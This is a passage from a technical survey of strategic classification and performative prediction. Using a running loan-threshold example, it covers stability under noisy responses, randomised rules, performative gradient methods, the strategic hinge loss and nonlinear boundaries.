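In the original loan example, every threshold from 1 to 2 is stable. Now suppose a tenth of applicants at every score never respond. At a threshold of 1.5, the others with scores between −0.5 and 1.5 move up as before, but the band below the threshold is no longer empty. The creditworthy people who stayed between 0 and 1.5 appear in the data, and the bank can admit them all by lowering its threshold to 0, without admitting any more bad risks in those data.

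Once it does so, the responsive applicants between −2 and 0 gather at 0, and none of them will repay. The bank raises its threshold just enough to exclude this cluster, but a cluster forms again at the new threshold, so the bank raises it again. When the threshold reaches about 0.95, it excludes so many creditworthy people that the bank does better by going back to 0, and the cycle restarts.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if a randomly chosen share of people, however small, do not respond and the rest follow the standard model, no threshold is stable, even against small adjustments. The proof covers any population with a single feature in which the chance of a positive label rises steadily with the feature and passes one half somewhere inside the range. In their simulation of 100,000 people, retraining settled when everyone responded but swung widely when almost everyone did.

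Stability returns if the population has a property called aggregate smoothness, which concerns the error of a second classifier on the data that a first one brings about. With those data held fixed, the derivative of this error with respect to the second classifier's parameters must exist and change continuously as either classifier changes. With a single threshold, it is enough that the presented scores have a continuous density that also changes continuously with the threshold. The noisy response density above meets both conditions.

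The proof uses a small step of gradient descent on the data produced when people respond to the current classifier. Under aggregate smoothness, the parameters after the step are a continuous function of the parameters before it. With one threshold restricted to a fixed range, we can plot this function inside a square, and a continuous curve from the left side to the right side must meet the diagonal. At that point, the step doesn't change the threshold. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to many parameters. The argument still holds if some people never respond, as long as the classifier's error on the original data also has a continuous derivative.

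The theorem guarantees only a locally stable classifier, which a small gradient step would not change. A classifier much further away may fit the same data better, and retraining may not find the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when the loss curves upwards strongly enough compared with how fast the data shift. More noise makes this condition easier to meet because it slows the shift. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that moving a threshold changes the share of people in any range of scores by at most the distance moved divided by 2σ. At σ = 0.5, a move of 0.1 changes any share by at most 10 percentage points. In their simulation with a σ of about 0.32, the large swings shrank.

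### A less extreme best threshold

In the one-feature setting described above, Jagadeesan and colleagues find that the standard model also leads to an optimal threshold at least as high as under any other response model that meets three conditions: nobody spends more than the decision is worth, nobody loses their acceptance because the threshold has fallen, and people with the same features respond alike on average whatever their true labels.

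This is because the standard optimum, which is 2 for the bank, is already just out of reach of everyone who is more likely than not to have a negative label. Under any behaviour that meets the conditions, raising the threshold would exclude no more bad risks and could only turn away creditworthy applicants. Under noisy response with distance costs, the optimum is strictly lower, provided that the standard optimum lies inside the range of possible features and thresholds. Lower thresholds also reduce the social burden on people who deserve acceptance.

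The table shows the bank's error rate at three thresholds, calculated from the crossing probabilities.

| Threshold t | Standard model | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 8.1% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 12.0% | 13.9% |

At t = 2, the bank's only errors are rejecting creditworthy applicants who stop short, give up or fail to notice that they need to move. At t = 0, its only errors are accepting bad risks who get over the threshold, and noise keeps most of them from doing so. The best threshold is 0 at every positive noise level, as it would be if nobody responded, but a bank that trusted the standard model would choose 2.

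Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated the optimum for 100,000 people, half with negative labels and scores centred on 0, and half with positive labels and scores centred on 1. The optimal threshold fell as either σ or the share of people who never respond grew. They also report that the optimal threshold returns to the standard model's as σ shrinks towards zero, which is hard to reconcile with their own crossing condition. As the noise shrinks, people's presented scores approach those of the standard model, but half of the people who move still end up just below the threshold, and the bank rejects them. In the loan example, the best threshold stays at 0 however small the noise becomes, and jumps to 2 only when the noise is exactly zero.

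### Randomising the rule

An institution can also make the rule itself gradual, by accepting people with a probability that rises with their features. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies this for a single feature. If the probability of acceptance never rises faster than the cost of changing the feature, nobody gains by changing it, so everyone presents their original value.

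The bank could accept nobody below −1 and everybody above 1, and raise the probability of acceptance evenly in between. Moving up by one unit would then add one half to that probability. The increase is worth 1, the same as the cost of moving, so people keep their current scores. The bank makes errors on 5% of applicants, all with scores between −1 and 1. With the hard threshold of 2 it makes no errors, but a fifth of the applicants, all creditworthy, raise their scores to reach it, at an average cost of 1.

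Randomising therefore makes the bank somewhat less accurate but saves its applicants a good deal of effort. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the moving costs that qualified people pay. On a scale where acceptance is worth 1, the gradual rule scores 0.95 and the threshold of 2 scores 0.90. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, there is always a rule that achieves the highest possible efficiency and gives nobody a reason to move. The result does not hold if moving costs count for less than accuracy.

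Randomising can also increase accuracy when the institution cannot raise its threshold high enough. In one of their examples, half of the people have a low feature value and half a high one, only the high group is qualified, and moving up costs half of what acceptance is worth. Every deterministic rule is right 50% of the time, because the low group copies the high group whenever it gains by doing so. A rule that always accepts people with the high value and accepts those with the low value half the time is right 75% of the time, because the low group no longer gains by moving.

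*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extended the idea to any number of features and any family of classifiers. The institution publishes a set of classifiers and the probability of using each, then draws one for each decision. The best such mixture can never be worse than the best single classifier, because a mixture may put all its probability on one classifier.

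Most of their analysis concerns two classifiers with equal probability. On the −1 to +1 scale, satisfying one of them is worth 1 and satisfying both is worth 2. This discourages gaming in three ways, which Geary and Gouk call dilution, deterrence and settling:

- Dilution affects people who could afford to satisfy either classifier but not both. They choose one, and the institution accepts them half the time instead of always.
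- Deterrence affects people who would pay between 1 and 2 to satisfy a single classifier. Half a chance of acceptance is not worth that much, so they do not move.
- Settling affects people whom one classifier already accepts. They may keep their half chance instead of paying to satisfy the other.

All three raise accuracy only if most of the people they hold back have negative labels. A good pair is therefore two accurate classifiers that people would have to game in different ways.

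Geary and Gouk tested pairs of decision trees on three datasets, with simulated best responses. The best pair beat the best single tree in strategic accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.15 for house prices, 0.08 for consumer credit and 0.13 for card fraud. These are the largest gaps over a range of difficulty levels for gaming, from one split of the data, so typical gains would be smaller. There was no gain when gaming was so hard that nobody did it or so easy that everybody did. Trees beyond the second helped little.

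They also compared randomising with keeping a single tree secret. Secrecy worked as well or better at first, but on the fraud data, once people had pooled about 100 decisions, they knew enough about the hidden tree to push its accuracy below that of the published mixture. People couldn't learn anything comparable about a mixture, because the next draw is always uncertain.

The main weakness of a randomised rule is that the institution has to commit to it. If nobody moves, the institution sees everyone's original features and would do better to drop the lottery. The bank could then accept everyone from 0 upwards and make no errors until applicants noticed. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their setting, an institution always has this incentive when a randomised rule beats the best deterministic one. They suggest giving the institution noisier features instead, because a limit on what it can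 see is easier to enforce than a promise to ignore what it knows. Geary and Gouk suggest audited or publicly verifiable randomness. Under either remedy, people with identical features may still receive different decisions, which the law may forbid.

### Choosing the temperature and measuring the noise

The temperature and the noise level σ both control how smooth the modelled response is. A learner can try several temperatures and keep the one that trains best. But σ is a fact about applicants, and how well training goes is not evidence of its value.

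Jagadeesan and colleagues propose estimating σ without deploying anything, by asking a random sample of people what they think the rule is. If the bank asked applicants what score they needed, the spread of the answers would give σ directly. This survey would miss errors of control, such as those of the exam students, who knew the pass mark. The learner can also save effort by studying only people within reach of some plausible threshold. If these are a fifth of the population, a result by Jagadeesan and colleagues implies that about one twenty-fifth as many observations give the same guarantee.

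They also bound the harm from a wrong estimate, but the bound is loose. With one feature, overestimating σ by 10% could add up to 46 percentage points to the error rate, and overestimating it by 1% could add up to 14. With 15 features, a 10% mistake makes the bound exceed 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The actual harm may be far smaller. In the loan example, misjudging σ does not reduce the bank's accuracy as long as its estimate is positive, because the best threshold is 0 at any positive value. Assuming no noise at all raises the error rate from 8% to 12% when σ = 0.5.

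Even a well-fitted temperature cannot replace σ. In the softened problem, two applicants with the same score and costs make the same move, which may be only partial. In the noisy response model, one may stay while the other moves all the way to the wrong place. For example, at temperature 1 with distance costs, the softened model led the bank to a threshold of 0, where it would expect no errors. If real applicants respond with σ = 0.5, that threshold is right, but the bank will make errors on 8% of them. Comparing temperatures on simulated applicants would not reveal this mistake if the simulation used the same softened decision.

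Using a measured σ as the temperature causes the opposite problem. If people are precise, σ is small, and the solver gets stuck at local peaks as it did at 0.2. A learner can avoid this by keeping σ and the temperature separate: it draws each person's error from the measured distribution, uses whatever temperature the solver needs to find that person's response, and then evaluates the result with hard decisions. For mixtures of classifiers, even this may not work. Geary and Gouk found that smoothing each component creates interactions between components that the real classifiers do not have, so they computed exact responses to decision trees instead.

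The most harmful mistake is to train with a gradual decision and deploy a hard one. Suppose the bank trains on the rule that raises the probability of acceptance evenly between −1 and 1. The response model correctly predicts that nobody will move under this rule. But if the bank then rounds each probability to a yes or a no, as software commonly does with a classifier's output, applicants face a hard threshold at 0. If they best-respond exactly, the error rate is 20%, compared with 5% if the bank had accepted applicants at random with the trained probabilities.

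## The two parts of the training gradient

Changing a classifier affects its loss in two ways. The new classifier makes different decisions about the features people already present, and people then respond by presenting different features. To separate these effects, let L(a, b) be the average loss of classifier a on the data that people produce in response to classifier b.

A deployed classifier θ faces the response to itself, so its loss in use is L(θ, θ). A change in θ changes both inputs at once, and by the chain rule

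dL(θ, θ)/dθ = ∂L/∂a + ∂L/∂b, at a = b = θ.

The direct gradient, ∂L/∂a, is the change in loss when the classifier changes but the features people present stay fixed. The response gradient, ∂L/∂b, is the change in loss that comes only from people presenting different features. The total gradient is the sum of the two.

Kehrenberg and colleagues picture L as a landscape over a square, with a along one side and b along the other. Every classifier in use lies on the diagonal, where a = b, and the optimal classifier is the lowest point on that diagonal. A stable classifier only has to be the lowest point on the line through it where b is fixed, so other points on the diagonal may be much lower.

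Two standard procedures use the direct gradient alone. In repeated retraining, an institution collects data under its current classifier, fits the best classifier to those data, deploys it and repeats. In repeated gradient descent, the institution takes only one small step along the direct gradient between deployments. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) attributes the limits of both procedures to their data, which show how people have responded so far but not how they would respond to the next classifier. If either procedure converges, it therefore converges to a stable classifier.

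Repeated retraining can settle quickly. Under the convergence condition that Perdomo and colleagues proved, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable classifier by at most a fixed fraction. If that fraction is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance at least about a thousandfold. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a procedure that finds a randomised stable predictor in nearly the minimum number of deployments when the institution wants high accuracy. The procedure needs no assumption about how predictions change the data. For the bank, however, every threshold from 1 to 2 is stable, so finding a stable one quickly could still leave an error of 10%.

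### What the bank misses by retraining

Suppose the bank's threshold t is between 0 and 2 and applicants have responded to it. The fifth of applicants whose original scores were between t − 2 and t now score exactly t. The bad risks in this cluster make up (2 − t)/10 of all applicants, and the creditworthy people in it make up t/10.

The bank now considers raising its threshold by a small step δ, on the assumption that everyone's presented score will stay the same. It would turn away the whole cluster, which removes errors on (2 − t)/10 of applicants and adds errors on t/10. It would also turn away the creditworthy people between t and t + δ, another δ/10. On the frozen data, the error changes by

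t/10 + δ/10 − (2 − t)/10 = (2t − 2 + δ)/10.

This is negative as long as t is less than 1 − δ/2. A bank that starts with a threshold of 0 and retrains after each small step will keep raising the threshold until it is close to 1, then stop with an error of 10%.

In reality, the cluster forms again at t + δ. For steps that end at or below 2, this second effect changes the error by (2 − 2t − 2δ)/10, and the two changes add up to −δ/10. The table gives the changes in percentage points for a step of 0.1.

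| Threshold t | Change with scores frozen | Change from people's response | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19 | +18 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −9 | +8 | −1 |
| 1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| 1.5 | +11 | −12 | −1 |
| 2 | +21 | −20 | +1 |

At a threshold of 0, the retraining bank expects raising the threshold to remove almost all of its errors, but nearly all of the bad risks move up with it. At thresholds above 1, most of the cluster is creditworthy, so excluding it looks expensive. The bank does not foresee that most of these people would also move up.

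The total gradient is −1/10 between t = 0 and t = 2, because the error in use there is (2 − t)/10. A bank that follows it reaches t = 2 and makes no errors. The frozen-data change has no derivative here, since a tiny step excludes the whole cluster at once, but the loss in use is smooth everywhere except at its minimum.

Retraining is also slow in this example. If the bank has 1,000 evenly spaced applicants, each retraining raises the threshold only to the next presented score, about 0.01 higher, so moving it from 0 to 1 takes about 100 deployments.

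### Differentiating through a response model

In SERM, the loss on one case is ℓ(h_θ(Δ(x; θ)), y), which contains θ twice. Differentiating the whole expression gives both parts of the gradient. If the software treats the presented features Δ(x; θ) as constants, it computes only the direct gradient, and training simulates repeated gradient descent.

Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, derive the response gradient for any response that is an explicit, differentiable function of θ. In the notation used here, it is

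response gradient = average over people of (∂Δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∂ℓ/∂x.

For each person, this multiplies how much their presented features depend on the classifier by how much the loss depends on those features. The rule applies to neural networks too, although ∂Δ/∂θ is harder to compute for them.

For example, the applicant at −1 in the softened model at temperature 1 presents a score about 0.024 lower when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.1. Their margin, x − t, would fall by 0.1 even if they presented the same score, so their response accounts for about a fifth of the total drop.

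### Estimating the response from past deployments

An institution with no model of individuals to differentiate through can estimate the response gradient from its own record of deployments, as Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) showed in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*. Their method, performative gradient descent, requires no account of what people want or how hard it is for them to change, but it does assume an overall shape for the data. For example, the institution might assume that a feature always follows a bell curve with a known variance v and a mean f(θ) that depends on the classifier in some unknown way.

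The method works as follows:

1. Make the first few updates by repeated gradient descent, recording the classifier's parameters and the estimated mean each time.
2. Deploy the current classifier, collect a sample, and estimate the current mean.
3. Average the derivative of the loss with respect to θ over the sample. This is the direct gradient.
4. Subtract the current parameters and mean from those of several earlier deployments. Fit a linear relationship between the differences in parameters and the differences in means. Its slope is an estimate of df/dθ.
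5. Calculate how the average loss would change if the mean moved, and multiply this by df/dθ. The result is the response gradient.
6. Take a small step that reduces the loss according to the sum of the two gradients, and return to step 2.

The assumed shape matters in step 5. For a bell curve, the derivative of the average loss with respect to the mean is the average of ℓ(z; θ)(z − f)/v. Raising the mean makes values above it more common and values below it rarer, so the average loss rises if the values above it tend to have higher losses.

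Izzo and colleagues use an example to show why the extra term matters. Let the loss on a data point z be θz, and let z have mean a₁θ + a₀ with a₁ positive. The loss in use is a₁θ² + a₀θ, which is lowest at θ = −a₀/(2a₁). The direct gradient is the mean, a₁θ + a₀, which is zero at θ = −a₀/a₁, so the stable point is twice the optimum.

A shop setting a price is one example. Suppose it sells 10 − θ units on average at a price of θ, and its loss is the negative of its revenue, so that a₁ = 1 and a₀ = −10. The best price is 5, which earns 25. Repeated gradient descent keeps raising the price until it reaches 10, where nothing sells, because each step treats sales as fixed, and a higher price would then earn more.

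With performative gradient descent, the shop also uses its sales history. Suppose it sold 7 units on average at a price of 3 and now sells 6 at a price of 4. The direct gradient is −6, since charging 1 more for each of 6 units would earn 6 more. From its history, the shop estimates that raising the price by 1 loses one sale, worth 4 at the current price, so the response gradient is +4. The total is −2, so the shop raises its price. At a price of 5, the two parts are −5 and +5, which cancel, so the shop stops changing the price.

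Full retraining may not settle. If a₁ = 2, a₀ = 1 and θ must lie between −1 and 1, retraining jumps between the two ends of that range forever.

Izzo and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. In the spam test, ordinary users never changed their emails, while spammers shifted the mean of one feature in response to the filter. Performative gradient descent ended with about 9% lower loss than repeated gradient descent, and full retraining alternated between two filters that were both worse than the ones those methods found. In a regression test, where the deployed model changed the relationship between the features and the outcome, performative gradient descent reduced the loss more than tenfold. The gain was much larger in this test because the stable point is far from the optimum. Both simulations used data of the form the method assumes, so they show how well it optimises when that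 assumption holds but don't test whether it holds for real people.

The method also needs the data to have a smooth density that changes smoothly with the classifier, which rules out exact best responses to a hard threshold. Noisy responses meet this condition, but a single bell curve would describe the resulting data poorly.

### Choosing what to assume

The formula of Cyffers and colleagues needs a model of how people's features move, but no assumption about the shape of the data. Choosing between this formula and the loss-weighted average in step 5 affects how noisy the estimated gradient is. They compared the two on a simple problem, estimating the centre of bell-shaped data that shifts in response to the estimate. With 15 features and an estimate already at the centre, their formulas imply that the loss-weighted average has about 81 times the variance of the gradient estimate that follows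 people's movements. Subtracting the best possible constant from the losses reduces this to 8.5 times, and the gap still grows with the number of features.

An institution can also learn how people move while it trains the classifier. In another version of their method, Cyffers and colleagues start by assuming that nobody moves, then use data from each deployment to improve a linear estimate of how far the negative class shifts. Early training is therefore almost the same as repeated gradient descent. In simulations, the results were close to those with the true shift known in advance, but there is no proof that this version converges.

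Relying on past deployments also fails when the direct gradient is zero at the start, as Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*. The first few updates then do not change the classifier, so there are no differences from which to estimate the response, and performative gradient descent stays where it is even if the total gradient is far from zero. The bank would have this problem if it started at its stable threshold of 1.5, because it would never observe how applicants respond to a different one.

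Hamaguchi and colleagues solve this with deliberate experiments. At each step, their method deploys the current classifier and two altered versions for every parameter, one with the parameter slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. In a simulation, the method moved away from a starting point where repeated gradient descent, full retraining and performative gradient descent all stayed stuck. But with 16 parameters, a single step would take 33 deployments. A variant reuses most of the estimated responses from earlier steps and updates them one parameter at a time, so after the first step it needs one or three deployments per step.

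Modelling how the data respond can be more efficient than experimenting. When the data's mean depended linearly on the parameters, the fastest method in their tests estimated that relationship from a set of earlier deployments and then optimised the resulting model. On the problem that had trapped the other methods, this method improved at first but then stalled because its assumptions about the data were wrong.

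### When people adapt slowly

The analysis so far assumes that people respond fully before the institution next collects data. Real applicants may need months to open an account or pay off a debt. An institution that measures the response too early will underestimate it.

Suppose that after a price change, the shop's average sales move a tenth of the remaining way to their new level in each period. Raising the price by 1 then reduces sales by 0.1 in the first period but by 1 in the long run. If the shop treats the first-period drop as the whole response, its total gradient will be zero at a price of about 9.1. In the long run, that price earns about 8.3 instead of 25.

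Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, adapted their method to this situation. The new mean of the data now depends on two things, the deployed classifier and the previous mean. The method estimates both dependences from past deployments and uses them to calculate the long-run response:

long-run response = (effect of the classifier in one period) / (1 − effect of the previous mean).

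For the shop, the effect of the price in one period is −0.1 and the effect of the previous mean is 0.9, so the long-run response is −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, as it should be. With many parameters, the numbers become matrices and a matrix inverse replaces the division. The institution can therefore optimise for the long run without waiting for people to finish adapting to each classifier.

In one simulation, the method came close to the best possible long-run result with only 50 deployments, even though the population took 64 periods to complete 99% of its adjustment. In a spam simulation, it found the optimum in 6 deployments, while repeated gradient descent settled on a filter with about 10% higher loss. The original method also reached the optimum, but it had to wait for spammers to adapt after each change.

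### Using only the loss

An institution that doesn't want to assume anything about individuals or the shape of the data can still compare the losses of slightly different classifiers after people have responded to each. If the bank is at t = 1 and tries thresholds of 0.9 and 1.1, it will see errors of 11% and 9%. The error falls by 2 percentage points as the threshold rises by 0.2, which gives the correct total gradient of −1/10.

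With many parameters, testing each one separately is expensive. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, instead pick a random direction u of length 1 and compare two classifiers on opposite sides of the current one. For d parameters and a distance r, the estimate is

(d / 2r) × (loss at θ + ru − loss at θ − ru) × u.

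On average, this equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average loss of all classifiers within distance r of the current one. Smoothing rounds off kinks like the one in the bank's error at t = 2, so the method works even if the loss has no derivative at some points. A variant halves the number of evaluations by comparing each new loss with the one from the previous round.

The main drawback is noise. In ordinary machine learning, we can evaluate both classifiers on the same cases, so much of the random variation cancels out, but here we have to evaluate them on different data. If the bank measures each of its two error rates on 1,000 new applicants, the difference has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with a true difference of 2 points. The estimated gradient would have the wrong sign about 7% of the time.

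Liu and colleagues prove that their method finds an approximately flat point of the smoothed loss, even when the original loss is neither smooth nor convex. The number of loss values needed for this guarantee grows with the square of the number of parameters, the inverse cube of the distance r, and the inverse cube of the permitted size of the remaining gradient.

They tested the method on credit data with 11 features that simulated applicants could change, giving exact best responses to a hard decision. Each method could use 30,000 loss values, each from one applicant. The two-sided version had the lowest training loss in all four samples of the data, but its test accuracy was only slightly higher, at 76% to 78% compared with 75% to 78% for earlier methods of the same kind. These loss values are easy to get in a simulation, but a real lender would have to publish a different classifier for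 almost every one.

### When the total gradient misleads

The total gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current classifier. Following it leads reliably to the optimum if the loss in use is convex, but Perdomo and colleagues showed that this loss can be non-convex even when the ordinary loss is strongly convex and the data shift in a simple way.

The bank has this problem at very high thresholds. At t = 8, the threshold is too high for any applicant to reach, so the bank rejects everyone and has an error of 50%. A slightly lower threshold would change nothing, so the total gradient is zero and the threshold stays at 8. Retraining does better because nobody has changed their score. The bank's data therefore contain everyone's original scores, and the best threshold for those data is 0. From there, further retraining raises the threshold to about 1 and cuts the error to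 10%.

In some settings, the loss stays convex however strongly people respond. Cyffers and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers and several common loss functions when the negative class shifts in proportion to the classifier's weights and the shift makes the classes harder to separate. If the shift makes them easier to separate, the loss can become non-convex even when the shift is small.

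When there may be several low points, the institution has to try classifiers that are far apart. It can deploy fewer of them if it uses all the data from each deployment. These data show how any other classifier would perform on the current population, so the institution is uncertain only about how the population would change. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses this idea to rule out poor classifiers without deploying them.

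The institution may also have too few past deployments to estimate the full response. Performative gradient descent needs at least as many deployments as there are parameters, and the version for slow adaptation needs about twice as many. With 16 parameters, a platform that updates every few days could complete the minimum 16 deployments in a couple of months, but a bank that revises its policy every quarter would need four years. If people react to a summary, such as a credit score, and not to the individual parameters, Izzo and colleagues suggest estimating only the response to that summary, which takes far fewer deployments.

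Noise makes slopes estimated from small differences between deployments unreliable. Suppose each of the shop's estimates of average sales may be wrong by up to 0.1. If it compares prices that are 1 apart, the estimated slope will be between −1.2 and −0.8. If the prices are only 0.1 apart, it could be anywhere from −3 to +1. Larger price differences reduce this error, but they cause another one if demand is curved, because the slope between distant prices may differ from the slope at the current price. The effect of noise gets worse near the optimum, where the steps are small because the total gradient is small. In the convergence proof in Izzo and colleagues' first paper, the procedure therefore stops once the gradient falls below a set size.

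Differentiating through a response model avoids both the deployments and this kind of noise, but the gradient is only as accurate as the model. Suppose applicants will move at most 1, but the bank's model assumes they will move up to 2. Between t = 1 and t = 2, the bank calculates a total gradient of −1/10 when the real one is +1/10, so it ends up at t = 2 with an error of 10%. A bank that ignored the response gradient and retrained on real data from t = 0 would stop near t = 0.5, with an error of 5%.

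## Exact formulas for linear classifiers and implicit derivatives for neural networks

The sigmoid method smooths the decision and then searches for each person's best move, and both steps introduce errors. When the classifier is linear and the cost is the distance moved, the exact best response has a formula, so neither step is needed. The best response to a neural network has no such formula, so the learner has to approximate the response and then differentiate the approximation.

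### The exact response to a linear classifier

Take a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b that accepts when the score is at least 0. Moving one unit in the direction of the weights w raises the score by ‖w‖, the length of w, and no other direction raises it faster. A rejected person therefore has to move a distance of −f(x)/‖w‖ to reach the boundary, and does so if that distance is less than 2:

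Δ(x) = x − (f(x)/‖w‖²) w, if −2‖w‖ < f(x) < 0,

Δ(x) = x, otherwise.

For example, let w = (3, 4) and b = −10, so that ‖w‖ = 5. An applicant with features (1, 0.5) has a score of −5, is 1 unit from the boundary, and moves to (1.6, 1.3). An applicant at (0, 0) has a score of −10, is exactly 2 units from the boundary, and stays.

After people respond, the classifier accepts everyone whose original score was above −2‖w‖. This is the bank's shifted threshold with many features instead of one. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) uses this shift to show that responses need not reduce a linear classifier's accuracy if the learner knows the cost exactly. The learner can take the best classifier for people who do not move and subtract 2‖w‖ from its constant. In the example, b would go from −10 to −20, and each person would receive the same decision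 as before, though some would now have to move to get it.

### A loss that keeps the margin

Linear classifiers are often trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), because the number of errors has no useful slope. The loss is zero when the score is on the correct side of 0 by at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way. Together with a penalty on large weights, it favours classifiers with a wide margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training case. When several classifiers fit the training data perfectly, those with wide margins tend to do better on new cases.

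In 2022, Levanon and Rosenfeld showed that applying SERM in the obvious way, by putting the responded features Δ(x) into this loss, makes the margin useless for choosing between classifiers that make people move. Everyone who moves stops exactly at the boundary, where the score is 0 and the hinge loss is 1, whatever their label and wherever they started. The margin is therefore zero once a single training case moves.

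The bank's best threshold, t = 2, shows the damage. The score here is x − 2.

| Applicant | Original score | Presented score | Hinge loss on presented score | Strategic hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy | 1.9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Creditworthy | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Not creditworthy | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The ordinary hinge loss is the same for the two creditworthy applicants, although one can easily reach the threshold and the other would give up if the threshold rose slightly. The loss is zero for the bad risk, who would get a loan if the threshold fell by a little more than 0.1.

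Levanon and Rosenfeld fix this by measuring how far a person's original features are from the place where the final decision changes, which is 2 units behind the published boundary. This gives the strategic hinge loss in the last column:

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + 2‖w‖)),

where w·x now stands for the whole score, including the constant. The formula contains no best response, so the learner can use ordinary gradient descent without solving anyone's problem. Rescaling the weights also leaves the modelled behaviour unchanged, unlike in the sigmoid method, because the term 2‖w‖ grows with the score.

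In simulations with a few dozen training cases, both losses came close to the best possible accuracy when the classes were far apart, but the strategic hinge did so with fewer cases. When the classes were closer together, training on responded features never reached the optimum. Its accuracy was poor even on the training data, so the problem was the optimization, not overfitting.

With one known cost and a free choice of b, the learner can get the same classifier even more simply by training an ordinary classifier and then subtracting 2‖w‖ from its constant. This works because substituting b′ = b + 2‖w‖ turns the strategic hinge into the ordinary hinge on the original features, with b′ as the constant. The two methods therefore solve the same problem in different variables, although Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld argue that the strategic hinge is necessary because the two-step procedure may produce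 a poor classifier. The strategic hinge becomes useful when no single shift fits everyone, for example when some people want to be rejected, or when the learner is unsure of the cost.

### Other costs and unknown costs

For costs based on other measures of distance, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld replace 2‖w‖ with the largest increase in score that a person can achieve at a cost of 2. Suppose each unit of change in either of two features costs 1 and the costs add up. With weights of 3 and 4, people change only the second feature and gain up to 8 points, compared with 10 under Euclidean distance.

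Even a small mistake about the cost can greatly reduce accuracy. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider costs that differ in how expensive it is to move in each direction. For any two such costs, they construct a population for which each cost has a linear classifier that makes no errors, but any classifier that makes no errors under one cost misclassifies half the people under the other. This population is a worst case built for that pair of costs, and typical losses may be much smaller.

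Their remedy is to minimise the highest loss over a set of plausible costs. This is difficult with the strategic hinge because it is not convex. For a person with a positive label, the loss contains the concave term −2‖w‖. Adding 2‖w‖ turns this person's loss into max(2‖w‖, 1 − w·x), which is convex because it is the larger of two convex functions. Averaged over everyone, the necessary penalty is 2‖w‖ times the share of people with positive labels. They prove that, with the matching penalty for each possible cost, training converges to the classifier with the lowest worst-case penalised loss.

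They also correct an error in Levanon and Rosenfeld's guarantee for new data. Under the corrected guarantee, the error rate on new people is with high probability at most the average strategic hinge loss on the training data plus a term that halves when the amount of data quadruples.

### What a curved boundary changes

Raising the threshold works for linear classifiers because responses shift a flat boundary without changing its shape. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld's *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* examines how responses affect curved boundaries. People still get accepted if they start within 2 units of a point the published classifier accepts, so the accepted region grows by 2 units in every direction and the rejected region shrinks.

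Curvature describes the effect on shape. At any point on a smooth boundary in two dimensions, the curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the boundary best. It is positive if the accepted side is inside the circle and negative if the rejected side is. At an ordinary point, people's responses change it to

κ / (1 + 2κ).

An accepted disc of radius 3 thus acts like one of radius 5, and a rejected disc of radius 3 acts like one of radius 1. A rejected disc of radius less than 2 disappears, since everyone inside can get out. Separate accepted regions may merge, and a rejected region with a narrow neck may split in two.

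Some decision rules become impossible, whatever the learner publishes. No classifier can end up accepting only people in a disc of radius 1, because accepting a single point lets in everyone within 2 units of it. Accepted regions that are narrow strips or have sharp corners are also impossible. Suppose the qualified people fill a square with sides of 10 units. Following the bank's example, the learner could publish a smaller square with sides of 6. After people respond, this acts like the original square with rounded corners. It rejects the qualified people in the cut-off corners, which make up 3.4% of the original square's area.

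A large enough neural network can approximate practically any boundary, but it loses this ability when people move in response to it. Suppose people can move up to 2 units along a line, with one qualified person at 0 and unqualified people at −0.5 and 0.5. To accept the qualified person, the classifier must accept some point within 2 units of 0, which at least one of the unqualified people can also reach. In a population of many such groups far apart, a flexible classifier would be right every time if nobody moved, but the best possible strategic accuracy is two thirds, the same as rejecting everyone.

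Real data are unlikely to be arranged so awkwardly. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld also sampled two classes from bell curves and calculated the highest strategic accuracy that any classifier could achieve. This maximum fell below 100% as the classes came closer together, and fell further when people could move farther. But even when the classes overlapped heavily, it was still well above the best linear classifier's accuracy.

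People's responses can also erase differences between classifiers. For example, suppose each rule rejects only people at some finite list of isolated points. These rules can produce any pattern of decisions on any finite set of people, but after people respond, they all accept everyone. More generally, parts of a published boundary may not affect anyone's final decision, so changing those parts during training achieves nothing.

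### Climbing the raw score

With a neural network, there is usually no formula for the nearest accepted point, and the yes-or-no decision has no slope that a search could follow. A common shortcut is to assume that people maximise the raw score minus the cost:

maximise over z: f(z) − c(x, z).

Perdomo and colleagues used this kind of response in a credit-scoring simulation. They assumed that borrowers wanted to reduce their estimated probability of default, not just get below a cutoff. This could be realistic for a lender whose interest rates depend on the score. In *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026), Geary and colleagues examine whether the same kind of response approximates how people respond to a yes-or-no decision, and find that it does so poorly.

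Their cost is the squared distance divided by 2ε, where a larger ε makes movement cheaper. If the classifier is linear, the shortcut gives

z = x + εw,

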